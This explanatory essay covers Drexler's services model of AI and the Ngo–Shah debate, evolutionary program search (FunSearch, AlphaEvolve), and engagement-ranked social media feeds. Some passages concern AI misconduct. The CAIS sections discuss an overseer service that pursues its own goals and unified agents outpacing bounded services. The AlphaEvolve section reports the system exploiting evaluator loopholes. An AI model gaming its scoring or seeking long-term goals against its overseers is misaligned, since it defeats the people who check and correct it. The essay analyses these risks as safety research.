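Ngo gives three reasons why services wouldn't include an entity that optimizes extremely hard, and none assumes that the services would be weak. First, each service would be fairly specialized and would optimize only over its current episode of work, not over the whole future. Second, a collection of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent, because its members can compete with and criticize each other. Third, there would be little demand for a single AI to carry out large projects by itself if a system of services could do them equally well. He is saying that services wouldn't include a unified agent with long-term goals, which is compatible with Drexler's strongly optimized components.

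Ngo's main objection in *Comments on CAIS* is that it is harder to ensure that a more powerful service is safe by itself, but less powerful services are harder to combine in a way that can compete with a unified agent.

If Drexler's four assumptions hold, the first half of the trade-off is wrong for many services. A translator can get better at translating without becoming more capable at anything else. The first half is much more convincing for services whose jobs are hard to limit, and some of the most valuable jobs are. In the discussion under his post, Ngo described chief executives as about the most maximizer-like people there are. They have clear measures of success and can move into new countries, influence politics or change the lives of millions of employees. Doing the job well also means dealing with situations nobody could have listed in advance, such as a hurricane hitting a factory.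 Shah agreed that a service doing this job would be risky, but thought it would still be markedly different from a system that literally maximized a long-term goal.

The second half of the trade-off is about combining services. Ngo doubts that complex tasks divide neatly. For most of the time he was writing his post, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations, essays and broad background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the post. He also points out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, a single system that contains them once is likely to be more efficient.

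Dividing the work also requires something to coordinate the pieces. Ngo imagines an overseer, a service that carries out arbitrary tasks by assigning jobs to other services. It would need broad knowledge of the world and superhuman planning, and probably training episodes of any length so that it could monitor long projects. An overseer with goals of its own could use the other services to achieve them. This is a difficult case for Drexler because it breaks the assumption that the objective is limited in time. Even strong optimization would not remove the overseer's long-range planning, because its task requires it.

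Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, in which case the main disagreement would be about how well such a system could compete. Shah said he would make that argument himself. He added that a service can have broad understanding, and that services would become dangerous if they acquired long-term goals. Ngo and Shah agreed that the crux was how far complex tasks can be divided.

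Ngo also expects unified agents to arrive eventually and overtake the services, partly because they would optimize harder for improving themselves. When Shah asked why, Ngo answered that a long-term goal gives an agent reasons to improve itself, while services improve only as far as slow, cautious people direct them to. Shah thought this effect was probably not huge but accepted that it made faster self-improvement by agents more likely. Drexler also expects people to build AGI unless someone actively prevents it, and he hopes that superintelligent security services will have made the world more stable by then. His case therefore requires services strong enough to contain a system that optimizes hard with fewer restrictions.

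### Broad models on narrow jobs

Drexler wrote in 2019 that competencies far from a system's task would be "reliably absent", such as theorem proving in a vision system or vehicle guidance in a translation system. This is true of the valve and the chess engine, but not of a translation service that runs on a general language model, which can also write code, discuss medicine and suggest a route across town.

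The reason may be that every extra seat slows a race car, while an extra ability may barely affect a neural network's performance. Suppose a developer scores translators out of 100 for quality and subtracts 5 points for using the whole computing budget. If an off-task ability uses 1% of that budget, removing it gains 0.05 points. A developer whose tests can't detect differences smaller than half a point will never notice the gain, however long the project continues. The process can therefore apply many bits of optimization and still leave the ability in place.

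If the developer made the charge ten times as heavy, removing the ability would gain a detectable half point. But a design that improves translation by using 10% more of the budget would then have to be 5 points better to be worth keeping, up from half a point. A charge heavy enough to remove unwanted abilities also removes some wanted quality. In this form, Ngo's trade-off applies to the design of a single service.

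Some off-task abilities even raise the score. A translator that understands chemistry handles chemistry textbooks better, so optimizing for translation preserves the knowledge. Shah and Drexler's disagreement about unified systems is partly about how common this is. Drexler told Shah that direct links between fields such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek are probably sparse because of how tasks are structured rather than because of human limitations. Shah suspected that human limitations were the reason. For any particular task, he expected an opaque, well-integrated system to outperform a modular one given enough data, computing power and capacity, but he thought the modular system would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

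A commenter proposed testing this by training one network to play the video game Mario and another to translate Greek, with their internal layers connected, to see whether training strengthens the connections. If Drexler is right, the connections should stay weak. Nobody in the discussion reported trying the experiment.

Optimizing for ordinary business costs can also favor broad models over specialized ones. Suppose a custom translator would cost $50,000 to develop and save one cent per request compared with a general model. It would pay for itself only after 5 million requests, and many companies will never have that many. Those companies would minimize their costs by renting the general model, with all its extra capabilities.

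Drexler anticipated part of the problem. He wrote that developers can choose the weight on computing costs to shape the system, and that this weight need not match real prices. He listed other ways to limit a service from outside, such as metering its knowledge, training it on a focused curriculum, or distilling a large model into a smaller one that holds less information. Developers would have to choose to take these measures, and a company under pressure from cheaper competitors may decide not to.

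### Drexler's 2023 reassessment

In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler reviewed his report section by section. He thought its abstract model of how people develop and organize AI fit the facts quite well, although the technology had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, but now a single general technology was translating, summarizing, writing code and answering medical questions.

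He didn't regard this as a refutation. Developers still adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and prompts, which he said improves performance, lowers cost and makes behavior more reliable. He summed this up as "Generality facilitates specialization". He also pointed to research in which much smaller models, trained for single tasks, outperformed large general ones. That supports his older claim that optimization for a task can produce something small and focused. But the small models learned from large ones, so developers had to build a broad system first, and that system still exists after the small one is finished.

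Drexler concedes more on other points in the reassessment. In 2019 he had argued that putting general ability into a single agent would add complexity for little benefit. He now wrote that language models undercut that argument significantly but not decisively, and that they suggest general agents may be easier to develop than he had thought. He found it "far from reassuring" that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could readily act out the worst kinds of agent. Depending on the prompt, the same model can pursue a bounded goal or propose a plan for conquering the world. Its focus on a task comes from training and instructions, and he described the result as flawed but bounded.

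Building services on general models changes what strong optimization can accomplish. In the 2019 argument, a service couldn't form a perverse plan because it lacked the knowledge and planning ability. A service built on a general model has both, and is held back by a learned tendency to stick to its job. Such tendencies can be fairly reliable, but a new prompt or a little further training can change them, whereas neither would give the 2019 argument's services the abilities they lacked.

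His comment on the section about strong optimization is more doubtful than the original. He wrote that language models do show the pressure he had described, because developers keep making them smaller and more efficient when nothing else is at stake. But better capabilities increase demand, so more copies run, and total resource use and effects on the world grow. If each answer takes a tenth of the computing and people ask for a hundred times as many answers, total computing rises tenfold. A price per answer keeps each service economical but does not limit the services' total resource use.

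Drexler added that Darwinian pressures bring out agent-like tendencies over evolutionary time, and that AI evolution can be fast. This is also selection pressure, but it acts on the whole population of services, and no developer sets its objective. Customers and companies keep whichever systems they find most useful, with no deadline and no penalty for off-task effects unless a law or contract imposes one. Drexler's later essays for AI Prospects still base the case on systems with bounded goals. A developer can give a single service such a goal, but the market that selects among services has no bounded goal.

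## General search methods applied to narrow objectives

Drexler's argument depends on developers optimizing each service hard for a narrow task, and he expects AI systems to do more and more of this optimization. Researchers have already built such optimizers. Their search method works on almost any problem whose solutions a computer can score, but each run optimizes only for the scoring function the user supplies.

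### From network designs to evolved programs

Engineers used to choose the layout of a neural network by hand, deciding how many layers to use and how to connect them. Neural architecture search, which Google researchers popularized in 2016, automates this choice. A search program proposes a layout, trains a network with it, measures the network's accuracy on examples held back from training, and uses the result to choose the next layout. Engineers call this field AutoML, for automated machine learning.

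Early searches for neural network designs could only rearrange parts that people had already invented, such as standard layers. AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, started from empty programs and basic mathematical operations. It changed programs at random, kept the ones that learned best, and arrived at small neural networks and backpropagation, the standard method for training them. Random changes rarely improve a program, so the search had to test enormous numbers of programs.

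AutoML-Zero belongs to an older tradition called genetic programming, which evolves programs through random changes and selection. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that the main difficulty with genetic programming is listing the permitted kinds of change in advance, which requires a lot of knowledge about the problem to do well. Their system, FunSearch, has a language model propose the changes instead.

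### The FunSearch loop

A FunSearch user writes a program that scores solutions and usually a skeleton, a working program with one function left for the system to improve. The best-known example is the cap set problem, which concerns lists of n numbers in which each number is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these lists in which no three add up to zero in every position, counting totals of 3 and 6 as zero. In the card game Set, where n = 4, a cap set is a layout of cards containing no valid set. Mathematicians want to find the largest possible cap set for each n, but they know its size only up to n = 6.

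The skeleton for this problem starts with an empty collection and repeatedly adds the highest-priority list that doesn't break the rule. FunSearch changes only the function that assigns priorities, which initially gives every list the same priority. Any priority function produces a valid cap set, though it may be small.

In each round, the system takes two earlier versions of the function from a database and puts them into a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, followed by the header of an unwritten third version. Codey, a language model that Google adapted for code, then writes the third version. An evaluator runs it, scores the resulting cap sets, and discards the function if it crashes, takes too long or produces invalid output. The remaining functions go into the database and can appear in later prompts. Codey's parameters never change, so the system improves only through the functions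 added to the database.

FunSearch splits its database of functions into separate groups, called islands, which evolve independently. It does this because always building on the best functions could fill the database with near-copies of one idea that no small change improves. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one from the best function on a surviving island.

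Within an island, FunSearch clusters functions that have the same scores on all the test inputs. It picks a cluster with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the cluster's score and T is a setting called the temperature. With T = 1, a cluster that scores one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. The temperature falls as the island fills, which favors high-scoring clusters more strongly, and then jumps back up, which makes lower-scoring clusters more likely to be picked again. Within the chosen cluster, FunSearch favors shorter functions.

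The published results took about a million samples from the model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate the search space in eight dimensions at around 3^1,600, so picking out one particular set would take about 2,536 bits of optimization. That figure would be lower if many sets are equally good, but choosing the best of a million random sets would supply only about 20 bits. The rest must come from the skeleton, which excludes every invalid set, from what Codey has learned about sensible programs, and from building each round on the best programs from earlier rounds.

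Only 4 of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 lists in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. On a related problem, the search improved the lower bound on a constant describing how fast cap sets grow, raising it from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the evolved code, noticed that it treated certain positions symmetrically, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. That was the largest improvement in 20 years, but the upper bound is still 2.756.

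FunSearch also improved on a common rule for a more practical problem, online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and a program must fit them into as few equal-sized bins as possible. The common rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room. Starting from best fit, FunSearch evolved rules that do this only when the fit is very tight and otherwise leave a bigger gap for later items. On simulated sets of 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the evolved rule used 0.03% more.

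### What AlphaEvolve changed

Google DeepMind released AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the same basic loop with fewer restrictions.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one Python function of up to 10–20 lines | whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Samples from language models | millions | thousands are enough |
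| Time to score a candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors or AI chips at once |
| Effect of a larger language model | none | better results |
| Scores | one | one or several |

The user marks which parts of a program the system may rewrite. The prompt contains several earlier programs with their scores and can also include equations or research papers. The fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplies most of the ideas, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplies better ones. The models usually return edits, each pairing a passage of the old code with its replacement. Evaluators can test the new program on a small scale first and run harder tests only if it does well.

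AlphaEvolve needs fewer samples than FunSearch, but the number of samples is a poor guide to search effort. A million FunSearch evaluations at the maximum of 20 minutes each would take about 333,000 processor-hours. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating a single AlphaEvolve program, so 3,000 programs could use 300,000. Most problems need far less than either maximum.

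For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve also evolves programs that search for solutions. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, and is scored on the best result it finds. One call to a language model can then lead to a search through millions of candidates using little compute. Early in a run, the best programs tend to make large improvements from poor starting points, while later ones specialize in fine adjustments.

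Novikov and colleagues tested whether AlphaEvolve's evolutionary part matters by removing it and giving the models the same starting program every time, which is close to best-of-n sampling. With the same computing budget, the results were clearly worse on both problems they tried. Suppose one proposed change in 1,000 improves a program, and a record requires 15 such improvements. A system that keeps each improvement and builds on it needs about 15,000 tries, but one that has to get all 15 right at once needs about 10^45. One of AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication programs did take 15 successive changes. The advantage depends on each small step raising the score, which many problems don't allow.

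### Results in mathematics and engineering

Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. The researchers note that many of the matched solutions are probably already the best possible.

The most publicized result concerns matrix multiplication, an operation that computers perform constantly in graphics and AI. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. These methods also work on larger matrices, which are split into blocks so that the method can be applied again within each block. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, this takes five rounds, and AlphaEvolve's method reduces the count from 49^5 (about 282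 million) to 48^5 (about 255 million), or by about 10%. Some other methods use fewer than 49 multiplications for the 4×4 case, but they can't be applied repeatedly in this way.

Many of the other gains were small. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one, one more than the previous record. It also lowered the best upper bound on a problem Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets of numbers, from 0.380926 to 0.380924. These results illustrate Armstrong's objection to measuring optimization in bits, since an outcome can be extremely hard to reach and only slightly better than the last one.

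Small efficiency gains are worth more at a company the size of Google. Its data centers waste capacity when a machine runs out of memory but still has spare processing power, or the other way round. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule of a few lines for ranking the machines that could take each new job. Google deployed the rule across all its data centers, and it recovers an average of 0.7% of their computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important operation in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. The speedup took days of automated experiments, while engineers had previously spent months on this kind of work. AlphaEvolve also made part of the software that runs language models 32% faster.

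AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. Other design tools independently caught the same problem at a later stage, so that result is weaker evidence of what the system can do.

### Sixty-seven problems in 2025

A larger test followed in November 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev et al., 2025), whose authors include the mathematician Terence Tao, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. The paper also reports its failures. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. Georgiev et al. accept that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements.

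They found that a search can cost very little. On one problem about functions overlapping with shifted copies of themselves, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run the cheapest model many times, for a few dollars in total. It needed about twice as many calls as a stronger model, but each token (a short piece of text) of its output cost a thirtieth as much. The cheap model couldn't find the most elaborate solutions to a harder problem. Even so, mixing in a weak model sometimes worked better than using only strong ones, perhaps because its poorer ideas added variety.

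Advice from people greatly improved AlphaEvolve's search for small Nikodym sets in a finite grid of q² points. For every point in the grid, such a set must contain all the other points on some line through that point. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly q log q points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, without saying how. AlphaEvolve immediately did much better and eventually reached that figure. For q = 10,201, q^1.5 is about 11 times q log q, ignoring constant factors.

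When the researchers wanted a general formula rather than a solution for one problem size, they got better results by showing AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small sizes. Working on several related sizes in the same run also helped, because a search program that does well on one size is often a good starting point for others.

The scoring method also affects how well the search works. In one problem, the goal is to find how many cylinders can all touch one another. A score that only counts touching cylinders doesn't improve as two cylinders move closer together until they meet. A score based on the distances between them rewards each small improvement, and it made the search faster and more successful. Georgiev and colleagues also saw the system exploit loopholes, for instance when a condition was supposed to hold everywhere but the evaluator checked it at only a limited number of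 points.

In one case, the researchers connected three systems in a way that resembles Drexler's picture of cooperating services. AlphaEvolve found a construction that worked for many grid sizes in three dimensions, the reasoning system Deep Think derived a proof, and AlphaProof turned the proof into a form a computer could check. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

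Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding solutions that combine known ideas and that people had missed because the search took too much time and effort. They don't think it is the right tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

### Later versions

Others soon built open versions of AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) tests another on nine problems. The system, also called CodeEvolve, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of them, and it outperformed OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six when all three had the same budget. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is weaker because it relies on published figures and not on a new run under equal conditions. Still, CodeEvolve did well with models whose parameters anyone can download, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on Google's private models.

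*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the same loop to a new subject, software that computes with encrypted data without decrypting it. A programmer supplies new instructions, a new starting program and a new evaluator.

In theoretical computer science, AlphaEvolve has helped find structures used in proofs that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* stresses that any such result needs a proof that a computer can check or an expert who confirms it.

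### The no-free-lunch theorem

Even a search method that can pack bins, multiply matrices and speed up chips cannot be the best at every problem. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, states that all search methods perform equally well on average over every possible problem, as long as they don't recheck options.

The simplest case has two options, A and B, each of which scores 0 or 1. There are four possible problems, because each option can have either score. A method finds a 1 on its first try in two of the four, whether it starts with A or B. Seeing A's score doesn't help predict B's, because B is still equally likely to score 0 or 1. Even with millions of options, a method that moves toward good scores does no better on average across all possible problems than one that moves away from them, since the scores already found don't help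 predict the rest.

*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, an essay on whether a single simple method could underlie general intelligence, quotes the exact condition for the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem holds if and only if each problem's probability stays the same when the scores are shuffled among the options. Real problems don't meet this condition, because two programs that differ by one line usually do similar things and get similar scores. If the scores were shuffled, a program's score would be unrelated to the scores of similar programs, and AlphaEvolve would do no better than guessing. Shuffled problems vastly outnumber orderly ones, but people rarely need to solve them.

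The theorem therefore allows a method to work well on nearly every problem people care about, but only if its assumptions fit those problems. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve assume that good solutions have fairly short programs and that small improvements lead toward large ones. Romera-Paredes and colleagues leave theorem proving out of FunSearch's scope because it is unclear how to score a partly correct proof, and the search needs such scores to guide it toward better solutions.

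The essay contrasts a compact general optimizer, which applies one process to everything, with an ensemble of narrow ones. It leans toward ensembles as an explanation of human intelligence because people seem to develop specialized brain circuits for skills they practice. A commenter identified another kind of system, which keeps no fixed set of specialists but can create new ones when needed. AlphaEvolve is a good example because its general loop writes a specialized search program for each problem, and often for each stage.

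This loop is general largely because of the knowledge in the language model, which proposes workable changes far more often than random editing would. FunSearch's results hardly depended on which model it used, as long as the model had seen enough code, so knowledge of code may have been sufficient there. AlphaEvolve improved as its models did, and it also used written advice and research papers, which takes more than knowledge of code. The four-dimensional construction in the November study came close to one in a paper that the researchers hadn't given AlphaEvolve. The model may have learned related ideas in training.

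### Which kinds of breadth are narrow

A single AlphaEvolve run has a narrow objective, but the system isn't limited to that objective, because the next user can supply a different evaluator within hours. A company would therefore be wrong to describe its optimizer as narrow just because each job has a single score.

The system has broad competence, and its language models contain far more knowledge than any one problem requires. But the data center rule it produced only takes a job's needs and a machine's free capacity and returns a number, so the rule has no off-task capability. A very broad system under strong selection pressure thus produced something narrower than any of today's translation services. FunSearch's preference for short functions works a little like the resource penalty Drexler wants, because FunSearch is less likely to build on a function with extra code.

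The reach of evolved code depends on how people use it. During the search, the code only has to work on the evaluator's machines, but once Google adopts it, a few lines can affect every data center the company owns. Google's engineers limited this effect by restricting the form of the output. The scheduling rule only ranks machines that other software has already approved for the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it. Similarly, the change that sped up Gemini's training altered how the software divides up the work but not the calculation itself.

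### Whether optimization is a bounded task

AlphaEvolve is a good test of Drexler's claim that optimizing a service is itself a bounded task, because it already has several layers of systems that improve other systems. It can evolve search programs, the prompts that guide their evolution, and the code that trains the models it relies on.

So far the evidence mostly supports him. Each search program has a time limit, and the run uses the computing budget its operator provides. The published results required the system only to write code for an evaluator to score. The loop that drives the search is an ordinary program that does not make plans, and the language models inside it answer one prompt at a time.

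The objectives, however, are often unbounded. "Find the largest cap set" has no stopping point, like Minsky's goal of playing the best possible game of chess. The limits come from the setup around the search. An evolved program gets 1,000 seconds on a particular machine, but if it could reach other computers, selection would favor programs that used them. Drexler's claim is therefore safest when restricted to tasks whose developers enforce the resource limits they specify.

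Deciding what to optimize is a much broader task than optimizing it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the unstated constraints and the scoring that would lead it to valid solutions. Each run was bounded, but people kept rewriting the task between runs. An automated system that took over that job would have to work out what its users want.

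A long series of bounded tasks can also add up to something unbounded. AlphaEvolve has made Gemini cheaper to train, and Novikov and colleagues suggest that the next generation of models could learn from its results and so improve the next AlphaEvolve. They describe the gains so far as moderate and the feedback as taking months, but 100 successive 1% cuts in training time would reduce it to about 37% of the original. Drexler expects this kind of progress, but his argument about bounded tasks applies to each step and doesn't limit the number of steps.

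All these successes also come from problems that a computer can score by itself. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments. Google improved data center scheduling with a simulator built from past records, so testing poor candidates used only computing time. Suppose a charity wants the fundraising letter that brings in the most money. No simulator predicts people's responses well, so the optimizer would have to send thousands of versions to real people and learn from their replies. The task would still have a budget and a deadline, but the search itself would affect the world, because every letter it tested would be an attempt to influence someone.

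## Recommender systems that optimize for engagement

Social media companies already run searches of this kind on real people. A recommender system is a program that chooses which posts, videos or products to show each user, and a feed is the list it produces. Companies usually score these choices by engagement, meaning reactions a computer can count, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Every reaction gives the system more data for its next choice.

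Engagement is a proxy. People often react to things they value, but someone may also reply to a post because it made them furious.

### How a feed chooses a post

Large feeds generally start with retrieval. Users write far more posts each day than a platform could score for every reader, so quick methods narrow all the posts down to perhaps 1,000 candidates. Some come from accounts the reader follows and others from accounts that similar readers liked.

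A trained model then estimates how likely the reader is to react to each candidate in various ways. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023), in April 2023 Twitter (now X) used a system that predicted ten types of engagement, including reposting, replying, watching a video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

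The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(long view) + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. Here are two posts with made-up probabilities, where a like has a weight of 1 and a long view has a weight of 5.

| Post | Like | Reply | Long view | Score if a reply counts 10 | Score if a reply counts 2 |
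|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| An angry political post | 3% | 5% | 2% | 0.63 | 0.23 |

When a reply counts 10, the angry post wins easily. When it counts 2, the photo wins, although the model's predictions haven't changed.

Companies adjust the weights through live experiments, or A/B tests. They give one group of users the current weights and another group a new set, then compare how much time each group spent on the platform, or how many people came back, over days or weeks. If the new weights do better, everyone gets them.

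### Where the optimization happens

Picking the highest-scoring post from 1,000 candidates applies about 10 bits of optimization compared with picking one at random, the same as best-of-1,000 sampling from a language model. This is a very simple run-time search. The system scores each candidate once and, unlike a chess engine, doesn't look ahead, so it doesn't consider how the reader's next session might go.

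The number of bits of selection falls as the reader scrolls. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), the X users studied saw a median of 94 posts a day. If all 94 came from a single batch of 1,000, the last would only have to be in the top 9.4%, which is 3.4 bits. Platforms fetch new candidates during the day, so the real figure is probably higher.

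Retrieval adds more. If it found the best 1,000 posts for a reader out of 100 million recent ones, that would be another 16.6 bits. Many of these bits are easy to get, since a random post is likely to be in a language the reader doesn't know. Retrieval is also too crude to find exactly the best 1,000.

All these bits measure optimization of the predicted score. How much they raise actual engagement depends on how accurate the predictions are, which depends on training the model to match a vast record of past reactions.

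Live experiments apply selection pressure to the whole system. Keeping the better of two versions applies one bit of selection, so a company that ran 100 such tests and chose correctly every time would apply 100 bits. Real tests are noisy, and many compare versions that hardly differ, so the practical gain is much smaller.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough estimate of optimization power in a real feed. The study captured the first 100 posts that each of several hundred users would see in X's ranked feed and in its chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts. The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological one. Three quarters of the chronological posts had 342 likes or fewer, so the median ranked post had more likes than over three quarters of them, which amounts to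 over 2 bits of optimization as measured by likes. Some of the gap must come from age, because the newest posts have had little time to collect likes. Likes are also an imperfect measure, because X ranks posts by each reader's expected reactions, not by total likes.

### A narrow objective with a very wide reach

A feed ranker optimizes a single number, and its abilities are also narrow. It can order posts but can't write one or hold a conversation, and it has learned mostly which people react to which posts. Its reach is enormous because billions of people use social media and a platform can change the weights for all its users at once.

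Unlike AlphaFold, a feed ranker models the people who use its output. It predicts only their reactions, and those predictions determine which posts they see next. The ranker can therefore influence people even though it has very little general knowledge, but only by choosing among existing posts.

Drexler's argument for strong optimization offers little reassurance here. Ranking a feed uses very little computing per request, which satisfies one of his conditions. But the engagement score can keep rising until users run out of hours, and it doesn't subtract anything for a reader's lost sleep or worse opinion of their neighbors unless the company adds such a term. Without such a term, better optimization doesn't tend to reduce those effects.

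In his 2019 report, Drexler lists "seductive and addictive" services among the risks of his own model, and notes that companies were already using AI to make games more addictive and to build comfortable filter bubbles. He expected advanced systems to have enormous scope for pleasing the people they harm, and thought that limiting the damage might raise intractable questions of values and policy because users welcome the service.

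He also gives the example of XiaoIce, a chatbot whose developers trained it to form supportive emotional relationships with people while making conversations as long as possible. XiaoIce is a much broader system than a feed ranker, because it can compose whatever reply will keep a particular person talking instead of choosing from existing posts. Its objective is still similar to viewing time.

### What engagement ranking selects

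Milli and colleagues tested how well engagement reflects what people want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the ranked feed would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, without knowing which feed it came from.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the typical spread of that measure among the chronological tweets. Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75 SD. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD each, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents by 0.17 SD.

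Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked feed. But users said they wanted to see the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 SD.

Readers of the ranked feed felt more of every emotion, including happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, which fits a system that selects for strong reactions of any kind. The researchers had predicted that the feed would make readers happier and less angry, because companies test whether users return, and pleasant feelings should bring people back.

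Milli and colleagues also rebuilt each person's feed from the ten tweets they most wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. It was about as hostile toward the reader's opponents as before, so asking people what they want doesn't remove the problem. This was a weak test, since choosing ten tweets from about twenty is only one bit of optimization, and the engagement ranker had already picked half of the twenty.

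Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This seems to conflict with the claim that engagement rewards hostility, but they compared only posts that X's ranker had already chosen. A moderate post has to score highly to get into the feed, so the comparison can't show whether hostility helps a post get in.

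### Whether feeds change people's attitudes

A recommender system that selects angrier posts does not necessarily make its users more hostile. Researchers usually measure affective polarization, or hostility toward the opposing political party, by asking people to rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

In the largest early tests, academics working with Meta ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election and published the results in 2023. In one experiment, they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. People used the platforms less and saw substantially different political content, but the researchers detected no change in polarization or political attitudes. They also detected no such change in other experiments that removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources.

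Gauthier and colleagues argue that turning off a ranker may not undo its effects. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, they paid US users to stay on either its ranked or its chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. Those who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one didn't change their political views, which matches the Meta result. Those who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became 0.14 SD more engaged and 0.12 SD more conservative on policy and current events. Affective polarization didn't change in either group.

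The proposed explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, particularly conservative activists, and that they kept following these accounts. The share of conservative posts was 9 percentage points higher even in the chronological feeds of people who had moved to the ranked feed. An experiment that turns the ranker off therefore compares two groups that the ranker has already influenced.

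This explanation is plausible but not certain. Only 24% of the participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it over the default, so they may react differently from other users. The shift also came mostly from Republicans and independents. The experiment tested X's feed as a whole, which may reflect its owner's preferences as well as engagement, so the conservative direction of the shift is weak evidence about other platforms.

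Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect of the content more directly. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model marked posts that expressed several of eight attitudes, such as support for political violence or for undemocratic practices. The extension changed nothing for three days. For the next seven, it moved the marked posts down for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group.

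Seeing fewer such posts made people warmer toward the other party by 2.11 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and seeing more made them colder by 2.48. The researchers compare this with about three years of the usual rise in hostility among Americans. The margins of error are wide, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first effect. A later version appeared in *Science* in 2025.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test on Facebook, X and Reddit during and after the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 desktop users to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months. Two alternatives moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also moved down posts with insults and outrage. Another replaced political posts with ones that challenged party stereotypes, and a fourth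 replaced them with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value. The fifth added news from credible sources.

Together, the five alternatives reduced polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one fell by about 1.5 degrees, compared with an average rise of 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or views about political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Three of the ten preregistered outcomes changed significantly. If the alternatives had no effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time, so the polarization finding would be weak by itself, but it is more believable because Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of similar size.

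Neither experiment found that calmer feeds drive people away. Piccardi and colleagues saw no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. In the longer test, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. If these results hold, platforms could remove much of the hostility with little loss of engagement, which suggests that the hostility is a side effect of their scoring and that their business doesn't depend on it.

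### How much small effects matter

These changes in attitudes are all small, and a skeptic can fairly say that the evidence does not justify the level of public alarm about feeds. Research cited by Milli and colleagues found that people often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, whereas the common account is that YouTube's recommendations lead them there step by step.

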